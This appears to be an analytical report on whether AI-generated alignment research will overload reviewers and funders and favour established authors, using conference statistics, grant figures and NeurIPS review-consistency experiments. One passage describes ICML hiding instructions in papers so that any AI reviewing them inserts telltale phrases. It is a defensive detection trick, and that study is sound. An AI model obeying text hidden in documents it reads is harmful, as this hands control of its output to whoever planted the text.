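# Will AI-multiplied alignment research overwhelm evaluation and entrench established authors?

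## The question, and how alignment research gets selected

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Conference reviewers, funders and laboratories steer the field by choosing which papers to accept, which proposals to fund, and which projects to give staff and computing power. AI systems now run experiments and write papers and proposals far faster than people can read them. The worry is that people who cannot keep up will judge research less on its merits and more on who wrote it, giving established authors and laboratories a lasting advantage.

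In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, which expert reviewers and a moderation board read in depth, and it funded 60. Suppose a similar round drew 8,000 applications, nearly all of them plausible, and the fund had the same readers. A reader who used to spend half an hour on a first-stage application would have three minutes. In that time they could read a summary and a list of names, but could seldom judge whether an experiment would show what the applicant hopes. Team capability is the only one of the five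 criteria that a hurried reader could still assess, so reputation could come to count for more without anyone changing the rules.

Tenfold growth is an assumption. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports that twelve funders in six countries received 57 per cent more applications in 2025 than in 2022. The Alignment Project also has no second round for comparison. Applications are closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

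### Automated alignment research

In automated alignment research, AI systems do much of the work of proposing, running or writing up studies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built one such system at the AI company Anthropic (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, 2026). Five AI agents work in parallel on a single fault in a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy (deferring to a user's stated belief over the truth). Each agent reads a shared survey of the literature, proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trains the model for about 30 minutes, receives a score on a set of benchmarks, shares the score with the other agents, and starts again. A run lasts up to 48 hours.

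The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven faults for which experienced researchers offered ideas. The comparison was uneven because the agents, unlike the researchers, could revise after each score, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The costs matter more than this comparison for how research gets selected. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour, and the agents produced more methods than a person could check by rerunning them.

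Chen and colleagues handled that volume by ranking the methods on a benchmark and using automated monitors to compare each short paper with the code behind it, rather than by looking at authors' names. This works where a benchmark can settle whether a method succeeded, but much alignment research offers no such test. In an essay on automating the field, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes experimental alignment work, which further experiments can check, from conceptual work such as describing threats, planning strategy and arguing that a system is safe. People check conceptual work mainly by thinking and arguing about it, and they often still disagree afterward.

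Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect people's role to change as automation proceeds. Early on, people set the research directions and weigh the evidence while agents run experiments. Later, agents propose whole lines of research, and people evaluate the results and allocate resources, much as a funder does with grantees. If they are right, alignment researchers would ordinarily be in the position of the AISI reader with three minutes per application.

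### Where selection happens

No single process selects all alignment research. A piece of work may go through several of the following, in any order, and many influential pieces never go through a conference.

| Selection point | Who chooses | How they choose | Do they see the author's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning conferences | Volunteer reviewers and area chairs | Written reviews and scores | Reviewers usually do not |
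| arXiv, an open archive of papers | Moderators | A check of topic and form, not of correctness | Yes |
| LessWrong, a discussion site | Readers and moderators | Votes, plus a few posts that moderators feature | Yes, with a score for standing |
| AI Alignment Forum | Vetted members and administrators | Members post freely and promote others' posts | Yes |
| Fellowships | Programme staff and mentors | A choice among people | Yes |
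| Grants | Funders' staff and outside experts | Shortlisting, then closer reading | Usually |
| Laboratories' own projects | Research leads and managers | Internal discussion | Yes |

Of the selection processes in the table, only conferences normally hide authors' names, so evidence from conferences covers the part of the field best protected from the influence of reputation.

The two forums go furthest in the opposite direction by building an author's standing into their rules. On LessWrong, users earn "karma" from votes on what they write, and the votes of high-karma users count for more. Readers can see a user's karma by hovering over the username. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to feature and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. At one stage, the site's rules on AI-written text were also stricter for first-time writers than for established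 users. The Alignment Forum, which the same team runs, is more selective. In 2021, about 50 to 100 members could post there without review, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Working on alignment professionally was not enough to join, and people were likely to be offered membership only after several existing members were excited by their work. The team explained that members need to be trusted because any of them can promote other people's posts. Newcomers can still get in by posting on LessWrong and hoping that a member notices.

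Funders see names because they are paying people to carry out a plan. The AI Safety Fund faced the same task as AISI on a smaller scale, picking one group of grantees from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Fellowships depend even more directly on judging the person, and the decision can matter a great deal to someone at the start of a career. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, a vendor's guide and so a weak source, puts the support for an Anthropic fellow at $3,850 a week plus about $15,000 a month of computing, and reports that more than 40 per cent of the first group later joined Anthropic.

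The public knows least about how laboratories choose their own projects. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) explain in *TASTE* that the choice matters because some proposals are far more important or tractable than others, and a poor starting direction can waste a lot of time. To study how well AI models judge proposals, they started with 93 that people had presented in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Colleagues in such a setting know each other, and outsiders can't count the proposals they turned down.

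### How peer review works

In peer review, researchers in a field judge each other's work before a journal or conference accepts it. At a large conference, organisers send each submission to several reviewers, who comment on it and score it. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, weighs the reviews for a batch of papers and recommends a decision on each. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do most of the reading, nearly always without pay.

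Editors and organisers can also reject a submission before any reviewer sees it (a desk rejection), usually because it is off topic, breaks a rule or is obviously weak. But on 1 December 2026 the scientist Stephen Turner reported, in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026), that a journal had declined his team's paper because there were more submissions than the journal could review. Archives that do no peer review can also run short of people to read submissions. SocArXiv, a social science archive, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Philip Cohen (2026).

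Under double-blind review, authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. But many authors also post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before or during review, usually on arXiv and under their own names. A reviewer can then find out who wrote the paper by searching for its title.

Reviewers have long relied on the writing as a cue, as well as the author's name. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that a polished manuscript used to be evidence of months of effort, and that reviewers took clear prose as a sign of clear thought. Now that AI supplies competent prose on demand, length and polish no longer separate good work from bad. A reviewer who loses that cue has to read more closely or find another, and the author's name is the easiest one to use.

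### Three separate claims

The worry is that AI-multiplied alignment research will overload evaluators, that they will rely more on reputation, and that established authors will become entrenched. Each claim could be true or false regardless of the others, and each needs different evidence.

Overload occurs when new work grows faster than evaluation capacity, the amount of competent reading and checking that a field can give to new work in a given period. Each piece then gets less scrutiny, or none. Shorter reading times per submission would be evidence of overload, and so would more rejections like Turner's, but a rise in submissions alone would not be enough. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, but Verma notes that its review committee tripled to 28,000 members. The conference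 therefore had more reviewers per paper, though whether it had more competent reading per paper depends on who the new reviewers were.

Reputation weight is the share of an evaluator's estimate that comes from the author's standing rather than from reading the work. A shift toward reputation is a rise in that share. The best evidence that overload causes such a shift would be an experiment in which a famous name helps the same paper more when reviewers are short of time. If the name helped equally under light and heavy workloads, reviewers might still be biased, but the volume of AI-assisted work would not be the cause. An overloaded funder could avoid the shift by drawing lots or using software to sort proposals. Reputation weight can also rise without overload if proposals look so alike that even a reader with plenty of time cannot rank them.

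Several people expect or recommend such a shift. Kusumegi and colleagues predict that journal editors will turn to markers of status. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the work on the 12 funders, advise agencies to put less weight on the written proposal and more on the lead investigator, the team and their earlier research. In RoRI's account, they also warn against concentrating money on people who have already succeeded. Within alignment, Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reasons that as AI makes experiments easy to run, senior researchers with good judgement about which research to pursue become more valuable, and that the field should invest heavily in them. None of this is evidence that evaluators have changed their behaviour. A case from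 2023 comes closer. After a surge of new users, LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* announced heavier moderation, "especially for newer users".

Entrenchment is a lasting advantage of established authors or ideas that newcomers of equal merit cannot overcome. The usual explanation is cumulative advantage, in which early recognition makes later recognition more likely, regardless of merit. The idea comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates said that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and for discoveries that others had also made independently. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have receive more. Recognition also brings money, equipment and good students, which help produce the next success.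 Merton cites six American universities that awarded 22 per cent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but trained 69 per cent of the doctoral graduates who later won Nobel prizes. These figures fit cumulative advantage, but they would look much the same if those universities had simply admitted the ablest students.

A better test follows applicants who fell just above and just below a funding cutoff, since they were about equally good. A gap between their careers that grows for years would mean that early recognition explains part of the difference, while a gap that closes would mean that entrenchment is weak. Automation could weaken or strengthen entrenchment. At $4 an hour for an agent, people without a laboratory can afford to run experiments, but large laboratories can run thousands of such agents.

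### What a name tells an evaluator

Reputation can be evidence of merit. Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it, and observes that most real evaluation mixes the two. A reader cannot see which experiments the author ran and left out, or how carefully the author checked the code, but a record of results that held up is evidence about both.

Merton gives another reason why paying attention to names can be sensible. Leading scientists often discard papers that fall short of their own standards, so a paper they publish has already passed one demanding reader. He expected readers to rely on names more as publications multiplied, and cited a study in which the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 per cent of psychologists' choices of what to read. AI may make names a less reliable signal. An author who uses agents to publish ten times as many papers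 cannot vet each one as closely as before, and a record earned without AI is a poorer guide to work that a model mostly did.

Merton also describes how a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down a paper from which the name of Lord Rayleigh, an eminent physicist, was missing. When the committee learned who had written it, it found merit in the paper after all. The members had either missed the merit on first reading or imagined it on the second. In both cases they relied on the name, and they would not have reread the same paper if its author had been unknown.

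The question for anyone who selects alignment work is how much weight to give an author's name, and how much good work they will miss and bad work they will let through as a result. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to worry more about letting bad work through in alignment than in other fields. Physicists held on to the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon it, and the delay did little harm. If alignment researchers accept a mistaken argument that a system is safe, its developer may deploy the system before anyone finds the error.

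## Measuring whether output has outrun reviewing

Whether evaluators are overloaded depends on how much work arrives, how many competent people can judge it, and how long each judgement takes. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort of checking one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, must stay within the effort a research community can spare. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough work to keep many weak papers out. Ma argues that AI has reduced that work without reducing the work of checking by as much. The large machine-learning conferences, where some alignment research appears, publish figures on submissions, reviews and reviewers that can test part of this argument, but these figures don't include the hours that reviewers spend.

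### Submissions and reviewers

Submissions to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 18 per cent a year, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) have grown much faster. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, by a forum user called root, lists 4,955 for 2023, 7,304 for 2024 and 11,672 for 2025. ICLR's own retrospective (2026) counts 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, a rise of 67 per cent in one year.

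The count for ICLR 2027 appears to be about three times larger again. In a social media post of 8 October 2026, Hiemstra (2026) put it at 60,000 and attached a screenshot of another post, which said that the 2027 edition had received more submissions than all earlier editions combined. Neither post is official, but the two are consistent, since the four editions from 2023 to 2026 alone add up to about 43,500. The total may include papers that the organisers later removed for exceeding the new limits on submissions per author.

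*ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) gives a figure of 24,661 submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, which comes second-hand from a small news site. The table shows these submission counts alongside reviewer counts where available. The NeurIPS reviewer count comes from AI CERTS, a certification company and a weak source. The figures for the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) come from Verma and cover the whole programme committee. The 2025 AAAI figures are calculated from Verma's statement that submissions doubled and the committee tripled.

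| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2025 | about 14,500 | about 9,300 | 1.6 |
| AAAI 2026 | nearly 29,000 | 28,000 | 1.0 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.1 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 1.1 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | – | – |
| ICLR 2027 | about 60,000 (unofficial) | – | – |

The average load on a reviewer is the number of submissions times the reviews each receives, divided by the number of reviewers. ICLR 2026 collected 76,139 reviews for 19,525 submissions, or 3.9 per submission. It had 18,054 reviewers, so each wrote 4.2 reviews on average. If the same reviewers had to give 60,000 papers 3.9 reviews each, they would write an average of 13. To keep the load at 4.2, the conference would need about 55,000 reviewers.

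Finding that many reviewers is less far-fetched than it sounds, because conferences can require authors to review. The 2026 AAAI papers had 75,000 authors. 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, reports that ICLR 2027 required every submission to supply one qualified author to review at least three papers, unless none of its authors qualified. Anyone named on three or more submissions had to review at least six. If a fifth of the submissions supplied nobody, and each of the others supplied a different person who reviewed only three papers, each submission would get 2.4 reviews on average, well short of the previous year's 3.9. The six-review rule would raise that average, and having one person meet the requirement for several submissions would lower it.

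Up to 2026, the number of reviewers roughly kept pace with submissions. But that number is a poor measure of evaluation capacity when most of the new reviewers are also new to the field. ICLR's programme chairs make this point in explaining their 2027 policies. A field of stable size should eventually have enough qualified reviewers for every paper, but a field where newcomers far outnumber experts may not, however many people sign up. Early-career researchers may not spot common mistakes in experimental design or know whether a finding is new.

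Experienced reviewers are hard to recruit. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of past top reviewers, to judge proposals for its 2026 workshops, and 353 agreed. They had 454 valid proposals to assess, each needing at least two reviewers, or an average of at least 2.6 proposals per person. That is a light load, yet about two thirds of those invited did not take it on. The criteria included the quality of the organisers and speakers, so reviewers openly considered the people as well as the idea.

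When ICLR released its first 2027 reviews in November 2026, authors complained about them, and 机器之心 collected some of the cases. One author said a reviewer had asked what "standard deviation" meant. Another posted three reviews, two of them nearly identical and the third beginning with a chatbot's offer of a review. One reviewer admitted to lacking the background to judge the paper, which its author thought more honest than the confident scores he had seen from people who did not know the basics. Authors have always complained about reviewers, and a handful of posts can't show how common these problems are. But the cases do suggest that when reviewers are overloaded, papers can be read less carefully even if each still gets its full set of reviews.

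Open archives have no reviewers to recruit, so they restrict what comes in. In October 2025, Ma notes, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so quick to write. A year later arXiv decided to cap how much any one person can submit, as reported by Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*

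### What AI adds to an author's output

Measuring how much of the growth in submissions comes from AI requires comparing authors who use it with authors who do not, because submission counts alone cannot show this. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN (which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities), and 221,000 from the biology archive bioRxiv.

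The team detected AI use from the words in abstracts. It had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. The team classed a later abstract as AI-assisted if its vocabulary was similar enough to that of the rewrites, and counted its author as an adopter from that month on. It then compared how many manuscripts adopters posted before and after that month with how many similar non-adopters posted.

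Adopters' output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN. The gains were largest for authors who, judging by their names and institutions, were likely to find writing in English difficult. Among scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 43.0 per cent on arXiv, 89.3 per cent on bioRxiv and 88.9 per cent on SSRN. For those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 23.7 per cent on arXiv to 46.2 per cent on SSRN. So early AI writing tools increased outsiders' output most.

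These gains are per adopter. If a third of a field adopts AI tools and each adopter writes 36 per cent more, the field's total output rises by only 12 per cent. The team also sensibly excluded the core AI subfields, to avoid mistaking the boom in AI research for an effect of AI tools. So none of these percentages describes machine learning, let alone alignment.

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether readers can still judge a paper by its writing. They measured complexity by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough sign of a preprint's quality. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal with other measures, including promotional language, and in the 28,000 reviews of the 7,243 papers submitted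 to ICLR 2024, where they used reviewers' scores instead of publication.

The authors conclude that complex AI prose often hides weak science. Reviewers who recognised the style may instead have marked papers down for it regardless of the science, which would produce much the same data. Either way, complex prose, a cue reviewers had used for years, now means different things depending on whether a person or an AI wrote it.

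The authors predict from this that people who select papers may give more weight to a writer's background and institution. They call this ironic because it would take away what AI had given outsiders. Their prediction matches this report's concern about entrenchment, but their data, though extensive, do not test it. The study measured how much authors wrote and how reviewers received it, not whether any editor gave authors' names more weight.

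Its findings on reading point away from entrenchment, which some people had feared AI search would cause by sending everyone to the same famous papers. The team used 246 million arXiv views and downloads to measure what changed after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, those from Bing began to open books 26.3 per cent more often, and to open papers that were about two months newer and had fewer citations. Authors who adopted AI changed their reference lists in the same direction. They became 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, though not detectably so on SSRN, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and no better known than before. These shifts are small, but anyone who argues that AI steadily concentrates attention on established authors has to explain why early users spread theirs a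 little more widely.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect. People chose whether to adopt AI, and those who did may have been about to write more anyway. The way the study dates adoption adds to the problem, because an author who posts more papers gives the detector more chances to flag one. The detector was run only on abstracts, could not identify which co-author had used AI, and almost certainly missed people who heavily edited AI-generated text. The study also ends in June 2024, before models that reason at length or carry out research tasks. The researchers expect later effects to be much larger than the ones they found.

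### AI-written papers and reviews

Later figures come from detectors run on conference papers and reviews. The most widely quoted figure, which Ma takes from a report in *Nature*, is that AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, had scanned 19,490 of that year's papers and about 75,800 reviews, according to AI CERTS's *ICLR Spike Highlights Academic Saturation*. If the figure is right, AI wrote about 16,000 of the reviews, and people wrote an average of 3.1 of the 3.9 reviews each paper received.

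ICLR's organisers were more cautious with such tools. They ran two detectors over every review and told area chairs which reviews both had marked as entirely AI-written, but left the chairs to judge each review's quality. ICLR called detectors' accuracy "far from perfect", and its retrospective gives no total to check the 21 per cent against. In a notice issued during reviewing, the organisers had said they would act against a paper only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references.

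ICML looked for AI-written reviews using a method that does not depend on recognising their style. It hid text in the papers it sent out for review, instructing any AI that read them to include certain phrases. Reviewers whose reports contained those phrases had evidently given the paper to a chatbot, which the rules forbade. According to Semafor, this caught about 2 per cent of authors, and the organisers rejected their papers. The figure is best read as a minimum, since a reviewer could avoid detection by deleting the phrases. It also counts people, whereas the ICLR figure counts reviews, so the two are not directly comparable.

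The most careful check on detection comes from the 2026 position paper track of NeurIPS, which publishes arguments about the field rather than new results. Its rules allowed the use of AI for research, but limited its use in the text to copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs ran Pangram's detector on all submissions. The detector splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags those it rates as more than 75 per cent likely to contain AI text. A paper's score is the share of its passages that are flagged, so a paper can score 100 per cent even if AI didn't write every word.

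| Papers scanned | At least half of passages flagged | All passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets and evaluations, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets and evaluations, 2026 | 43.7% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

As a control, the chairs used 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, all written before ChatGPT existed. The detector flagged none of them, even at the lower threshold. The chairs then worried that long passages might hide small, permitted uses of AI, so they ran the detector again on passages of about 100 words. The share of position papers scoring 100 per cent fell from 28.2 to 2.2 per cent, but the shorter passages also made the detector less sensitive. When the chairs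 tested it on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, none scored 100 per cent.

A third check tried 12 ways of using AI on passages from ten of the old FAccT papers. The detector flagged none of the uses the rules allowed, from proofreading to translation, but did flag passages that AI had written from a one-sentence plan. It never flagged a passage in which AI had written a fifth or less of the text. Ten samples is a small number, but the check produced no false accusations, the mistakes the chairs had most reason to fear. The chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4 per cent) outright and, for another 123, requested evidence of the authors' own work, such as a version history.

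In 2026, the detector flagged every passage in 28.2 per cent of papers in the NeurIPS position track, but in only 2.1 per cent of those in the datasets and evaluations track. A position paper needs no experiment, so a model can produce all of it. Much conceptual alignment work needs no experiment either, and people find that work the hardest to check. If the pattern carries over to alignment, AI will increase output most where evaluators are already slowest.

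Checking is slow even when the only question is whether a cited document exists. To find invented references, ICLR 2026 used software to compare each paper's bibliography with databases and the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance over titles that authors had translated into English, so an area chair looked at each case first, and then the programme chairs checked every flagged reference by hand. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper.

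Some authors seem not to have read their own papers closely. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 arXiv papers with placeholders left in, including results that the listed papers themselves describe as simulated and due to be replaced by real ones. Shah notes that this does not prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. At the journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*), an editor-in-chief invited authors to discuss ten papers headed for desk rejection, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. Both sets of papers were selected because something looked wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

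### Separating AI from other causes of growth

Machine learning was growing fast before AI could write papers, as ICLR's chairs acknowledge. More people entered the field, and more jobs came to depend on publications. Any estimate of how much AI has contributed to the recent acceleration in submissions has to account for that growth and for resubmission, the habit of sending a rejected paper to the next conference.

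Resubmission inflates every count in this section, because each conference counts the same paper again. It can also reinforce itself, since good papers rejected after poor reviews are submitted again, and the ICLR chairs mention junior researchers with a backlog of such papers. The effect can be estimated roughly if we assume that authors resubmit every paper until it is accepted, with the same chance each time. The average number of submissions per paper is then one divided by the acceptance rate. ICLR accepted 32 per cent of submissions in 2025 and 27 per cent in 2026, which gives 3.2 submissions per paper in 2025 and 3.6 in 2026. The fall in acceptance would add about 16 per cent to submissions, but they actually rose by 67 per cent. Resubmission therefore explains a good deal of the number of submissions, but not much of that year's growth.

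Newcomers explain more of the rise in submissions. About a fifth of ICLR 2026's 19,525 submissions, or roughly 3,900, had no author qualified to review. The chairs say that conferences across the field attribute much of their recent growth to such papers. ICLR submissions rose by about 7,850 that year, so even if there had been no such papers in 2025, they could account for only half of the increase. The rest came from papers with at least one established author. Papers without a qualified author that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The chairs write that many papers without a qualified author clearly contained poor or AI-generated material, but that many others were excellent.

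Established researchers use the same tools, and ICML's programme chairs say these researchers feel the same pressure to produce more. Some of what they add is not really new work. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, complain of "thinly sliced contributions", many papers with small variations on one theme, and say generative AI has made the problem worse. ICLR suspected some authors of submitting several paraphrases of a single paper. Submission counts therefore overstate the amount of new knowledge awaiting review, but not the amount of reading reviewers have to do.

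If the unofficial count is right, ICLR's growth rose from 67 per cent in one year to about 200 per cent in the next. The number of researchers did not triple in a year, and acceptance rates would have had to fall enormously to have this effect. AI is the most plausible cause of most of that jump, but this is an inference from timing at a single conference. FAccT, which is closer to the social sciences, received 985 full papers in 2026, only 21.3 per cent more than the year before (FAccT, 2026).

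### What alignment's own figures show

FAccT has grown only modestly, so ICLR's growth can't be assumed to hold for alignment. The conference totals do not separate alignment papers from the rest, and much alignment work is never submitted to a conference. The most reliable count specific to alignment still comes from the Alignment Project's single grant round. AISI had planned a second round for the summer after its first grants, which would have provided a comparison.

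One round cannot show growth, but it does show how little close reading a well-funded programme can offer. AISI shortlisted about one application in eight and gave the rest only a quick first assessment. It then funded 60 projects, more than half of the shortlist, so nearly all rejections came at the first stage. Staff worked with each shortlisted applicant on the project's reasoning, plan and budget, which makes the shortlist hard to lengthen. With twice as many applications and the same staff, AISI would have rejected about fifteen in sixteen at the first stage.

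AISI does not say how much team capability counted at that stage. The three projects its announcement singles out have distinguished people behind them: LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded; the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT; and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. Announcements tend to feature well-known names, so these three are weak evidence about the other 57. Bergemann and Morris made their reputations in economics, so a fund that favoured established names could still admit newcomers to alignment while excluding people who are new to research.

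## Measuring how consistently reviewers judge the same work

Organisers can test whether a second committee would choose the same papers as the first, though nobody has an independent list of the best submissions to check either committee's choices against. In a consistency experiment, they send each paper in a random sample of submissions to two committees that work separately, then compare the decisions. If the committees often disagree, many decisions depend on who happened to read the paper. NeurIPS has run this experiment twice, in 2014 and 2021.

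### The 2014 experiment

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, describes the first experiment. Cortes and Lawrence drew about a tenth of that year's 1,678 submissions at random. They divided the reviewers into two committees at random, but split the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the necessary subjects. Authors replied to each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee did. In all, 166 papers completed the process.

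| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 21 + 22 = 43 papers, or 25.9 per cent. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the chance of the first accepting a paper and the second rejecting it would have been 0.25 × 0.75, and the reverse would have been equally likely, so they would have disagreed on 37.5 per cent. The actual committees disagreed less often than that, but their rate was closer to the random rate than to zero.

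About half of either committee's programme would have changed if the other had been in charge, and this is the result that upset people. The first committee accepted 43 papers, of which the second rejected 21. The second accepted 44, of which the first rejected 22, so they disagreed on 43 papers in all. A random draw would have changed three quarters of the programme. The overall disagreement rate is lower because it also counts the 101 papers that both committees rejected. The estimate of one half is rough because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that a second committee could keep anywhere from 38 to just over 60 per cent of the accepted papers.

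To find the source of the inconsistency, they split each review score into three parts: the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). After correcting for leniency, half of the remaining variance (1.27 out of 2.55) came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper and this much individual opinion, a second committee accepted a little over 60 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted.

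The third part could include careless reading as well as differences of taste, and the model cannot separate them. But people who know a paper well also disagree, and more reading time would not remove that kind of disagreement. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* reports that when NeurIPS 2021 authors ranked their own submissions, pairs of co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of two joint papers was better.

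### The 2021 experiment

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with five times as many papers when they were programme chairs in 2021, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They assigned each sampled paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then randomly split them between two copies of the paper. Neither group knew the other existed.

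| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Committees split | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

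The 580 papers in 2021 include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Leaving them out raises disagreement to 26.6 per cent (Huang, 2026, *The Review Lottery*), even closer to the 2014 figure. Some authors also put more work into defending whichever copy had the better scores, which could have made the two decisions more likely to differ. In 50 cases they replied only to the reviews of the better-scoring copy, but just two of those papers were accepted, so these cases had little effect on the results.

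Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed area chairs the other committee's reviews for the 203 papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions, and received answers about 99 of them. In 48 per cent of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. The chair stood by the original decision in 45 per cent and thought the other committee had been right in only 7 per cent. Some decisions differed because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

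Discussion did not bring the committees closer together. The correlation between their average scores for the same papers was 0.575 before authors replied and reviewers conferred, and 0.586 afterwards. So when three reviewers converge on a score, an area chair has little reason to think that three others would have reached it.

### Why stricter selection is more arbitrary

AISI's grant round was much stricter than NeurIPS, which accepts about a quarter of submissions. Beygelzimer and colleagues' data suggest that stricter selection makes the outcome depend more on chance. Area chairs had marked which of their decisions could move up or down a grade, and the conference had picked its best papers for talks and "spotlights". The team used these labels to work out what would have happened with a higher or lower bar.

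| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | The same, if both drew lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Without the weaker acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| With the stronger rejections added | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

At the strictest level, one committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists, barely more than random selection would produce. This may be in part because the organisers also considered how much a talk would interest a broad audience, which is a matter of taste. But the same pattern appears when the bar is raised only a little. With a lower bar, fewer accepted papers would change from one committee to the other, but the committees' advantage over random selection would stay at 35 per cent.

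A small example shows why strictness has this effect. Suppose 100 papers compete, and every committee can tell the best 40 from the other 60 but cannot rank those 40, so it fills its places from them at random. With 40 places, two committees choose exactly the same papers. With 20 places, each paper the first committee accepts has a 50 per cent chance of being accepted by the second, so on average the second rejects 10 of the first's 20 choices. With 10 places, the chance falls to 25 per cent, and the second rejects an average of 7.5 of the first's 10 choices. The committees are equally skilled in each case, but with fewer places they have to choose between papers they cannot tell apart.

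Organisers who track only the overall disagreement rate would miss this. In the NeurIPS data, that rate falls from 23.0 per cent to 5.8 per cent at the strictest level, because both committees reject nearly everything.

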